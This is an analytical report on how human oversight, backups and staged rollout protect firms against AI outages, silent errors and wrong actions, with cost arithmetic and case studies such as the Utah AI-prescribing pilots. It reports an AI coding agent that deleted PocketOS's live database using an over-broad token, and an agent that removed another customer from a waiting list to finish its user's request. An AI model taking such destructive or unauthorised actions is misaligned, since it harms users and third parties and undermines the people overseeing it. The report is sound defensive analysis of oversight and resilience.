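# Human oversight, backups and phased adoption as protection against AI failures in firms, and their costs

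## The claim and the terms it needs

Firms use AI systems to answer customers, score loan applications, write software and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other computer systems without a person approving each step. In this report, "AI failure" means that an AI system a firm relies on is unavailable, gives wrong output or takes a wrong action. Writers on management and regulation commonly recommend three protections against such failures: human oversight, backups and phased adoption. Automation researchers studied similar questions about aircraft, nuclear plants and factories decades ago, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work in its framework for overseeing AI.

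The claim is that a firm loses less and recovers sooner when its AI fails if its staff can still check the AI's work and do it themselves, if it has a backup ready, and if it adopted the AI in stages. These benefits should be large enough to cover the cost of the protections. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) make a version of this claim from inside a bank, Santander, in *When Not to Automate*. They argue that the usual return-on-investment calculations count cost per transaction, processing time and error rates, but leave out the spare capacity that cushions an organisation when its AI fails. They think a firm can rebuild manual fallbacks after letting them go, but at high operational cost.

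The claim breaks into six links:

1. People detect the AI's errors.
2. They can do the work without the AI.
3. A backup works when the first system fails.
4. Staged adoption limits the damage.
5. A firm with all of these loses less in a failure and recovers sooner.
6. The gain exceeds the cost.

No published study seems to compare how firms with and without these protections fare in the same AI failure. The evidence, such as experiments on reviewers or records of outages, covers separate steps of the claim, and a result about one step may tell us little about the next.

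Even supporters do not think the sixth link holds everywhere. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues score jobs from 0 to 1 for the resilience a firm would lose by automating them, and recommend keeping the human role at 0.70 or above. One of their own examples, a loan-approval job with no manual fallback and three other systems depending on it, scores about 0.61. On resilience alone, the bank could automate it. (The weights behind the score come from a consensus inside the lab, so the number records a judgement, not a measurement.)

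### Three kinds of AI failure

An outage is a failure in which the AI service stops responding or returns errors, so users can see it has failed. If a retailer's support chatbot goes down, for example, customers get an error message and staff soon find out. The retailer then needs another way to serve customers, such as a second AI provider, a simpler menu-driven chatbot, or staff on the phones. The second provider may also be down. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had overlapping disruptions of two to three hours in early September 2026, so a firm that used two of them could have found both unavailable.

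A silent error is a failure in which the AI keeps answering on time but its answers are wrong or getting worse. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, gives the example of a lender's credit model that gradually moves into a new customer segment. The model still scores every application within its time limit and every availability measure looks normal, but the scores become miscalibrated, meaning that the predicted risk no longer matches how often people default. Suppose that applicants with a predicted risk of 3% default 6% of the time. The lender is then mispricing all of those loans even though the system is still running. To catch this, someone has to compare new applicants with old ones and scores with outcomes, and decide beforehand how much miscalibration counts as failure. Shelby concedes that this is considerably harder when the firm rents the model through an outside interface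 and its version can change without notice.

A wrong action typically involves an AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out in other software. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains how it happened from the perspective of Railway, which hosted the data. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent sent a delete command using an access token stored on the customer's machine. The token happened to give control of the whole account, and the command went through an older interface that ran deletions immediately. The same deletion on Railway's dashboard could have been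 undone for 48 hours.

The two accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's AI-generated summary lists significant data loss and the deletion of all backups. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable and Railway recovered all the data. Railway, as the host, is an interested party, but it is also the one that knows what was on its disks.

Smaller cases follow the same pattern. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, describes an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request and could not reverse this.

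These failures need different protections. A second AI provider helps when the chatbot is down. It may not help with the credit model, because a second model built on the same past customers will probably misjudge the new ones in the same direction. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues state as a general rule that AI systems fail in correlated ways when conditions are novel, adversarial or ambiguous. A second provider would not have helped PocketOS, since the deletion took nine seconds. The protections that fit that case are narrow permissions, a delay before any deletion becomes final, and copies of the data that the agent cannot reach. Railway has since extended its 48-hour window to commands that programs send. Recovery also differs. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC told ITPro that the difficulty with agents is rolling back their mistakes without undoing legitimate work from the same period.

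### Oversight, fallback and phased integration

Meaningful oversight is checking by people who have the skill, time, information and authority to detect an error and stop or change the result. A firm can have a person sign off on every AI decision and still have very little oversight. For example, a loan officer who must clear 200 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. If the screen shows only a score and an "approve" button, the officer's skill and authority will not help much. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call such arrangements "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*.

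A firm cannot tell from its approval rates which kind of oversight it has. If reviewers pass 98% of outputs unchanged, either the AI is very good or nobody is really reading, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against conflating the two. They suggest measuring review time, how often reviewers override the AI, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The planted errors are the most informative measure, because two reviewers can have the same approval rate on ordinary files while one finds 40 of 50 planted errors and the other finds 3.

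Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three levels of it. Handover, the least demanding, means that people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means that people identify bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy means that people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, to the point where people and AI together outperform either alone. Handover is enough for an outage, but a silent error requires error detection, which is much harder, and a reviewer who overrides sound output adds new errors. Review protects against a wrong action only if it happens before the action is taken.

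Rodríguez Arias and colleagues treat people as a layer of protection whose failures do not correlate with the AI's. This is plausible if the reviewer works from the original documents, but much less so if they start from the AI's answer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, can then make the reviewer's errors correlate with the AI's.

A fallback is how a service continues, by hand or by another system, when the firm loses its AI. Shelby sorts a firm's dependencies on AI by what would replace them. A dependency is substitutable if another model or provider could take over within acceptable time and effort, degradable if the service could drop to a reduced or non-AI path, such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules, and irreducible if losing the AI means losing the service. A dependency can move from one class to another without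 anyone deciding it should. Shelby's example is a customer-service assistant with a staffed contact centre as its fallback. The fallback is sound at launch, but once the assistant takes most of the calls, the centre looks overstaffed, and each cut to it saves money now while removing some of the fallback. Shelby counts a manual path as real only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still work without the AI, and they use the path often enough to keep that ability.

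The second part of that condition is fallback skill, the ability of staff to do or check the work without the AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) identifies a rise in assisted output while unaided performance weakens as a warning sign. A firm's ordinary figures record only the assisted work, so it has to test staff without the AI to detect a decline in unaided performance.

Redundancy means having more than one component able to do the same job, so that if one fails, another can take over. It gives little protection against a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly separate components at once, such as two chatbots that run in the same data centre. The law mostly allows redundancy without requiring it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that under the EU's AI Act, redundancy "may" provide robustness, and argues that hospitals, banks and utilities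 should have a duty to keep essential services running through an AI interruption.

Phased integration means introducing an AI system in stages, widening its tasks or loosening review only after seeing results from the previous stage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends starting agents on clearly defined low-risk tasks, adding access and autonomy gradually, and withdrawing them after failures. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. A timetable that moves the AI from 10% of cases in March to 50% in June regardless of results doesn't meet this definition, because poor results wouldn't stop the expansion. It still limits how many cases an early fault can affect, but mostly it just delays wider exposure.

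### Resilience and the break-even point

Resilience is how little a firm's output falls after a failure, how fast it recovers, and whether the firm adapts its way of working in response. Engineers draw the first two as a curve of output against time. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the method to work by Bruneau and colleagues in 2003 on how communities withstand earthquakes. The total loss is the area between normal output and actual output. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), on metro disruptions, distinguishes that area from the depth of the drop, its duration and the speed of recovery. A deep, short failure can lose as much output as a shallow, long one.

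For example, an AI failure at a firm with no protections might cut output from 100 units a day to 60 for two days, after which output climbs back to normal in a straight line over three days. The firm would lose 2 × 40 = 80 units in the first two days and half of 3 × 40, or 60 units, during the recovery. The total loss would be 140 units, or 1.4 days of normal output.

A second firm has reviewers, backups and trained staff, which reduce its normal output to 96 units a day. In the same failure, its output falls only to 85. If it also spends two days at that level and three days recovering, it loses 2 × 11 = 22 units and then 16.5, for a total of 38.5 relative to its own normal output. It therefore loses 101.5 fewer units per failure than the unprotected firm. But it also gives up 4 units every day, whether or not a failure occurs, or 1,460 units over 365 days.

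The two firms do equally well when the number of failures a year equals the yearly cost of protection divided by the loss it avoids per failure, which is 1,460 / 101.5, or about 14.4. The protected firm does better from the fifteenth failure of the year, or from the tenth if the working year is 250 days.

| Case | Units saved per failure | Break-even failures, 365 days | Break-even failures, 250 days |
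|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 101.5 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Protected firm loses nothing in a failure | 140 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Protection costs 1 unit a day, output still falls to 85 | 91 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Output stays at its lowest for 20 days, not 2 | 623.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

The numbers are invented, but there is a reason for the pattern in them. Making protection perfect lowers the break-even point by less than a third, while cheaper protection or a longer failure lowers it far more. So the case for protection depends largely on what it costs on an ordinary day and how severe the rare bad failure is.

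The choice of measure can hide this. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) defines a system's overall resilience as its actual output over a period divided by its expected output, which is its normal output without disruption. Over the five days of the failure, the unprotected firm scores 0.72 and the protected firm, measured against its own normal output of 96, scores 0.92. Over a year with one such failure, with both firms measured against 100, the unprotected firm scores higher, at 0.996 to 0.959. A study that measures firms only during failures will therefore tend to favour protection.

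The arithmetic leaves out the quality of output and the firm's survival. During a silent error, the lender processes as many applications as usual, so a curve of applications processed would stay flat at 100. For AI, the curve therefore has to count correct output. Adding up areas also treats many small failures and one ruinous failure as equal if the totals match. A firm that would go out of business if it lost three weeks' output in one stretch has good reason to pay more for protection than the break-even sum suggests, much as people buy insurance that costs more than its average payout.

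### What the protections cost

The 4 units a day in the example stand for several kinds of cost:

- lower output in normal times, because work waits for a check
- pay for the people who review
- training, and practice at doing the work without the AI
- duplicate systems, such as a second provider's contract or separately stored copies of data
- delay, meaning the benefit the firm forgoes while it holds the AI back
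- reorganisation, as managers rewrite procedures and settle who may stop what

Some of these costs are easy to count twice. An hour of review costs the firm either the output the reviewer would have produced or the wage of an extra employee, but not both. Other costs, such as the output lost to phased adoption, occur only once. If an AI tool would raise output by 10%, and the firm brings it in evenly over six months instead of all at once, it forgoes 2.5% of a year's output. The costs of practice and duplicate contracts recur every year for as long as the firm wants the protection.

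Review does not necessarily cost less as the AI gets better. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort checking correct work. Some firms would then do better to delay the AI, or to use it without review and accept an occasional failure. The six cyber agencies, by contrast, advise putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency for AI agents, at least until security practices and standards mature. For an agent that can delete a database, that seems right to me on the PocketOS evidence alone, since an undo window costs so little. It is much less obvious for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

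## Why backups, people and staged rollout should limit damage

Engineers worked out the case for spare capacity in the 1950s for unreliable electronic parts, and organisational researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether it also applies to people and departments. Their theories bear on the first four links of the claim, from detecting errors to staged adoption. Theory alone can't settle how often these links hold in firms, but it gives conditions under which each should fail.

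### Redundancy and shared failures

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" with a flight that landed safely despite a rudder problem because the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought redundancy made airliners both reliable and adaptable. Reformers of public administration tended to treat overlap between agencies as waste, and he wanted them to see some of it as protection. A central step in his argument, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), is that nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

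A lender with a single credit model has nothing to compare the model's scores with. With two models, it can see when they disagree about an applicant, but not which is right. With three, it can use the majority's answer. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces this idea to John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to build a dependable computer from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. If three machines each give a wrong yes-or-no answer 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

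Suppose a firm buys chatbot services from two providers, each down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. That is about 53 minutes a year, compared with almost 88 hours for one provider alone.

If a tenth of each provider's failures have a common cause, such as a fault in a data centre that both use, both services are down for that reason 0.1% of the time. Each service is also down for separate reasons another 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009 of the time, or about 0.008%. Both services are therefore down about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

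| Arrangement | Time with no service | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 87.6 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| Three, a tenth of failures shared | 0.100% | 8.8 |
| Two, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.059% | 5.2 |

Even with shared failures, the second provider removes 78 of the 88 hours. A third removes only another 42 minutes, whereas halving the shared failures removes more than four hours. So a firm with two providers should usually spend any extra money on making them less alike, for example by choosing one that uses different data centres from the other.

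The size of the shared portion is hard to know. The 9.5 hours is an average, and most of it could come from a single three-day outage about every eight years. A firm that has gone five years without a shared outage might wrongly conclude that its providers fail independently.

Downer's cases show experienced engineers making this mistake. In 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash, and they restarted only after the plane had descended out of it. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up after its two guidance computers shut down almost together, because both ran the same software and it couldn't handle a number that large.

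A firm that backs up an AI model with a second copy of the same model repeats the Ariane arrangement. The copy may help if a server fails, but it will give the same wrong answer to the same input. Later measurements address the extent to which models from different developers fail together.

Idle backups can also break without anyone noticing. Downer gives the example of a reserve part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that the aircraft rarely used. US regulators objected in 1995 that the part could fail unnoticed and leave the plane one fault away from disaster. Similarly, if a password change in March locks a firm out of its second provider and nobody tries that provider until December, the firm has unknowingly gone nine months without a backup.

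### Normal accidents and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better components or more backups could make every system safe. *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, sorts systems on two dimensions. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Coupling is tight when steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. A post office is low on both. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom spread fast. Nuclear plants are high on both, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because the risk is built into the system, not because they happen often.

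An AI that drafts replies for a clerk to send is loosely coupled, because a bad draft has no effect until someone reads and sends it. An agent that reads a complaint, issues a refund, corrects the stock record and reorders the item is much closer to the complex, tightly coupled systems that Perrow considered most dangerous. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, since the conditions behind it did little harm until they combined. Railway's later undo window loosened the coupling. Perrow's theory gives a reason to prefer this protection to a duplicate copy, because a delay gives people time to understand an interaction they did not foresee.

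Perrow also thought it was hard for one organisation to handle both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, while tight coupling requires drilled responses that everyone follows immediately.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations manage it. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. All are complex and tightly coupled, yet they have very few serious accidents for the amount of dangerous work they do. These "high reliability organisations" keep spare people and equipment, and practise constantly. Downer notes that Rochlin and colleagues (1987) were critical of management models that cut redundancy for efficiency.

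Their answer to Perrow's dilemma is deference to expertise. The ordinary hierarchy applies in routine work, but when something goes wrong, whoever knows most about the problem decides, regardless of rank. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can halt flight operations. Similarly, a firm could let a call-centre worker who sees the refund agent misbehaving switch it off without finding a director first. This authority is part of meaningful oversight, and it costs less than most other parts.

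These findings may not apply to firms, for two reasons. The Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell which habits produce reliability and which any well-funded organisation would have. These organisations also get fast feedback, and people learn less from practice when results arrive late. A deck crew knows within seconds whether a landing went well, while a lender may wait a year to learn that its model has been misjudging applicants.

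### How backups can make things worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both schools against the history of US nuclear weapons. If Perrow was right, there should have been dangerous near misses, and Sagan found many. Downer cites the finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the missile-warning network nearly started nuclear wars. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan still judged that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected, though worse than outsiders had known.

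Unreliable components can make a reliable system if they are independent and work in parallel. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) accepts this basic engineering point, in a passage quoted in Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*. But Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites, as experts urged Congress to do after the attacks of September 2001, could increase the danger. His objections concern cases where the components don't meet those conditions, or where the people around them change their behaviour.

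One objection is that backups add complexity. A switch has to detect that the main system has failed and move work to the backup, and the switch can fail too. If it doesn't act in one of every 20 separate outages of the main service, the firm with two partly overlapping providers loses 13.4 hours a year instead of 9.5. Downer points out that duplicating the switch only moves the problem, because something must then choose between the switches. People can also make mistakes when switching. In the 1989 Kegworth air crash, one of the plane's two engines failed and the crew shut down the working one.

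Adding a component can also create a new common cause of failure. An extra guard might be working for the thieves. In a firm, a backup agent with permission to change the customer database is one more system that can damage it. If a firm reaches two AI providers through a single gateway and the gateway breaks, it loses access to both.

People also shirk, checking less carefully when they know others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody caught the fault, though we can't tell from the crash alone.

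Adding a second reviewer can make checking worse if both reviewers then put in less effort. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses 10%, and two such reviewers working independently miss 1%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 65%, together they miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, so the firm pays for two reviewers and misses more errors than it did with one. To do better than the single reviewer, each of the two must catch more than about 68%. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier models of redundancy in government for missing this kind of effect, because they took each agency's behaviour as given instead of letting agencies choose their effort.

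Sagan's last objection is that people who feel protected take bigger risks. A lender that adds human review to its credit model may decide that the model can now handle loans twice as large. If review halves the number of bad decisions but each one costs twice as much, the lender loses as much as before and has also paid for the review. Norman adds that conscientious staff will defeat any safeguard that stops them getting their work done, by propping open locked doors or writing down passwords. Staff seem likely to find ways around slow approval screens too.

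Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security force. Shared failures could make the force less effective overall, and shirking aggravated this, but greater risk-taking did not cause a backfire by itself. The simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are coherent but not whether real guards behave this way. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, which Sagan acknowledges. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit. This seems right for AI as well. Even with a tenth of failures shared and an imperfect switch, the second provider in the example removes 85% of the downtime. The case for a second reviewer is weaker because a reviewer, unlike a server, can respond to the presence of another.

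### People as the backup

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens to people when automation leaves them only monitoring and emergencies to handle. The examples come mainly from chemical and power plants, where a computer runs the process and an operator takes over if something goes wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers automate partly because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

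Taking over from a computer requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After a long period of watching a computer, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators are also likely to have to take over when the process is behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades without frequent use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Recent experiments have measured whether AI is having this effect on office workers.

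Operators also need to understand what the system is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding. Someone called in suddenly has to act without it. This matters more when an agent is halfway through changing a database than when a loan application needs a decision, because the application can wait until the next day.

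Studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Managers sometimes required operators to keep a log to stay alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Firms can use an alarm instead, but someone then has to notice when it fails. The problem is deeper if the firm installed the computer because it decides better than people do. The person checking it then has no better standard to check against, and Bainbridge calls the task "impossible". This applies to a credit model that weighs hundreds of variables, but much less to a chatbot that quotes the wrong refund policy, because a reviewer can look up the policy.

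Bainbridge argued that firms should still rely on people to handle some failures. The system should shut itself down if stopping costs little. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and if none is reliable enough and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, firms should not build the process. For other failures, staff need regular practice, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift or time on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so the training should cover general strategies as well as set responses. Automatic systems should also "fail obviously". A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is too large to correct, much as a chatbot's fluent answers hide its loss of access to current prices.

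Some of this advice conflicts with more recent proposals. Bainbridge thought that making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert was a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend planting errors for reviewers to find, which carries a similar risk, although a firm can reduce it by telling reviewers about the practice and removing any planted errors they miss.

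The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, since staff so rarely have to step in. A firm that bases its training budget on how often the AI failed last year will cut training after a year with few failures, when staff have had little practice. But if a system fails only once in ten years, the training has little chance to pay for itself, and Bainbridge did not try to work out when it would.

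In "The theory of graceful extensibility" (2018), David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, argues that any team or machine can handle only a limited range of situations, and that events will sooner or later fall outside it. Performance need not collapse when that happens if people can draw on neighbouring teams with capacity to spare. For example, if both of a retailer's chatbots fail on the busiest day of the year and the phone lines fill up, shop staff who know the products and have permission to answer customers can take some of the load, even if no recovery plan mentions them.

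Woods also says organisations tend to turn any improvement into more output or a faster pace, which uses up the slack that would have helped in an emergency. Shelby's shrinking contact centre is an example. The theory is hard to test. A firm can measure how quickly it switches to a second provider, but it can't easily measure its readiness for an event it has not imagined, and a manager could use the idea to justify almost any amount of spare staff.

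### What a staged rollout can reveal

Unlike a backup, a staged rollout limits how many cases a fault can reach before someone finds it. In Utah, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults on October 5, 2026. Patients scan their faces and fill in a medical history, and the software picks one of eight creams and gels or refers them to a doctor. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, doctors check only a sample. HealthDay reports that they check at least 10% once a month, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample.

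Suppose that 1% of the AI's prescriptions are wrong, that each patient gets one prescription, and that doctors spot every error. The chance of at least one error among the first 100 patients is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Among the first 500 it is over 99%. In the first stage, doctors stop any errors before they reach a patient. In the second stage, about four patients get a wrong prescription, and a doctor finds out soon afterwards. If Nolla had started with 10,000 patients and no review, about 100 would have got a wrong prescription.

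Rarer errors are another matter:

| True error rate | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.3% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 29,956 |

Testing before launch can fill some of this gap. Nolla's chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tried more than 10,000 cases beforehand. On the same assumptions, that many cases would have a 63% chance of revealing a 1-in-10,000 error, provided they resemble those of real patients, including unusual ones. But if the doctors reviewing the first stage catch only half the errors, the chance of finding a 1-in-100 error in that stage falls from 63% to 39%.

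Finding an error doesn't necessarily stop the rollout, so the pilot needs performance conditions as well as patient counts. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports two conditions for moving to the next stage. The AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time, and it must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should go straight to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract behind the pilot, requires Nolla to follow its safety protocol and allows changes only in writing with every party's signature. That should make it harder to loosen review just because the pilot seems to be going well.

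The 95% condition is fairly weak on 100 patients. An AI that disagrees with doctors 5% of the time in the long run would pass 62% of the time, and one that disagrees 10% of the time would still pass 6% of the time. Utah set a stricter test for Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions and must refer patients with signs of mania or suicidality to a clinician. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, Legion needs over 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000. An AI that disagrees 5% of the time would pass the first test only about 0.5% of the time. But an AI that disagrees just 1% of the time would also fail it one time in nine. Stricter tests delay good systems as well as bad ones, and acne cream probably doesn't justify as much delay as psychiatric medication.

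The hard-stop condition is a weak check if few such patients turn up during the test. If 2% of patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI misses 30% of them, it still has a 55% chance of getting through 100 patients without a miss. A firm that cares most about a rare kind of case should add examples of it to the test instead of waiting for them to turn up.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error, since doctors disagree with each other. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly asks companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI alongside how often they disagree with each other. Doctronic, an earlier Utah pilot, renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended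 in the first five months. That rate would fail Nolla's condition, but it is hard to say whether it is poor without knowing how often two doctors agree on such renewals. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so the state has started an independent review.

The early stages of a rollout can't reveal later drift, because a system that was accurate for the first 500 patients may become less accurate after a software update or a change in who uses it. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), written before Nolla's launch, objected that in several pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". How serious this is depends on how many cases doctors check. Suppose they check 100 of 1,000 prescriptions a month, and the error rate triples from 1% to 3%. If the firm investigates whenever a month's sample contains at least three errors,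 it has a 58% chance of noticing in the first month. It will also have a false alarm about once a year while the error rate stays at 1%. Spreading the same number of checks over weekly samples would let doctors see individual errors earlier, but evidence of a change would build up no faster.

Other failures appear only at scale. The first 100 patients probably answer the questionnaire honestly, but with thousands of users, people may learn from each other which answers produce a prescription. One mistaken rule in the software can affect every patient with the same condition at the same time, whereas the mistakes of 50 doctors would be more varied. The number of backup clinicians also has to grow with the number of patients. Nolla has clinicians available around the clock, and a few could look after 100 patients if the app stopped working for a day. With 20,000 patients, the same few clinicians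 would leave most people waiting, and even a perfect record in the first two stages would not have revealed this problem.

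## Economic models of what it costs to keep people able to step in

A firm that keeps clinicians on call and reviewers in practice pays for them every day, even when the AI works. Several recent economic models examine how much a firm should pay for this protection and how much it will choose to pay. They also bear on whether people can still check or do the work without the AI. Most of the numbers in these models were chosen to illustrate a mechanism, so the percentages that follow are not measurements of any firm.

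### Better checkers, weaker reviewers

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a firm whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker. For example, engineers might approve software changes that an AI tool has already scanned for faults. When the tool is down, they have to find the faults themselves.

The model uses signal detection theory, which treats finding an error as telling a faint signal from noise. Reviewers can always catch more errors by being more suspicious, but they will then reject more sound work too. Gan and Gan therefore hold the false-alarm rate, the share of sound work that reviewers wrongly reject, at 5%. The share of errors they catch is then:

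detection = Φ(√(B + K + G) − 1.645)

B is the evidence that people without specialist training would have, K is the skill of the staff, and G is what the checker adds, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The threshold of 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5%, and Φ, the area under a bell curve, turns the result into a probability. Skill and the checker enter the formula in the same way, so one can replace the other.

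Each period, the firm decides how much routine work to leave to its staff as practice and how much training to buy. It loses 15% of its existing skill per period and has to replace what it loses. The table compares three firms that differ only in their checker, each after a long stretch in which the checker worked.

| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Skill (K) | Detection while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
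|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the sum under the root is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, which gives 99.3% detection. Without that checker, the sum falls to 0.73 and detection to 21.5%. People with no specialist training would catch 12.6%.

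The firm ends up there because skill adds so little while the best checker is working. At a skill level of 0.48, one more unit would raise detection from 99.3% to 99.5%, whereas the same unit would take the firm with the weakest checker from 53% to 64%. Extra skill would help a great deal during a failure, but in the model a failure follows a working period only 3% of the time. Working spells last 33 periods on average, and less than 1% of a unit of skill is left after that long, so the firm would have to keep buying skill that it almost never uses.

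The firm in the table bears all the harm from the errors it misses and foresees that its staff will lose skill, so this is not negligence. Over the long run, the firm with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the firm with the weakest misses 15.0%. The firm with the best checker misses more only during failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the firm with the weakest misses 23.0%.

That comparison assumes errors are no more common during failures than at other times. If one software update disables the checker and introduces new faults, the firm will have kept too little skill, even by its own calculation. The model also covers only failures that people recognise, not silent errors.

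The pattern of failures matters as well as their frequency. Gan and Gan compare a checker that is down 20% of the time at random with one that is down for the same share of the time but in long spells. With random failures, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the firm whether or not the checker is working. With long spells, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. A firm facing rare but long failures therefore has less reason to prepare for them than to rebuild skill afterwards, and rebuilding takes time.

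### Retraining after the failure

Suppose a firm needs a skill level of 1 to do its checking without the AI and loses 10% of its skill each period. It starts training people on the day the AI fails, but the training takes four periods to help. If the firm starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To stay at 1 or above for all four rounds of decisions in that time, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

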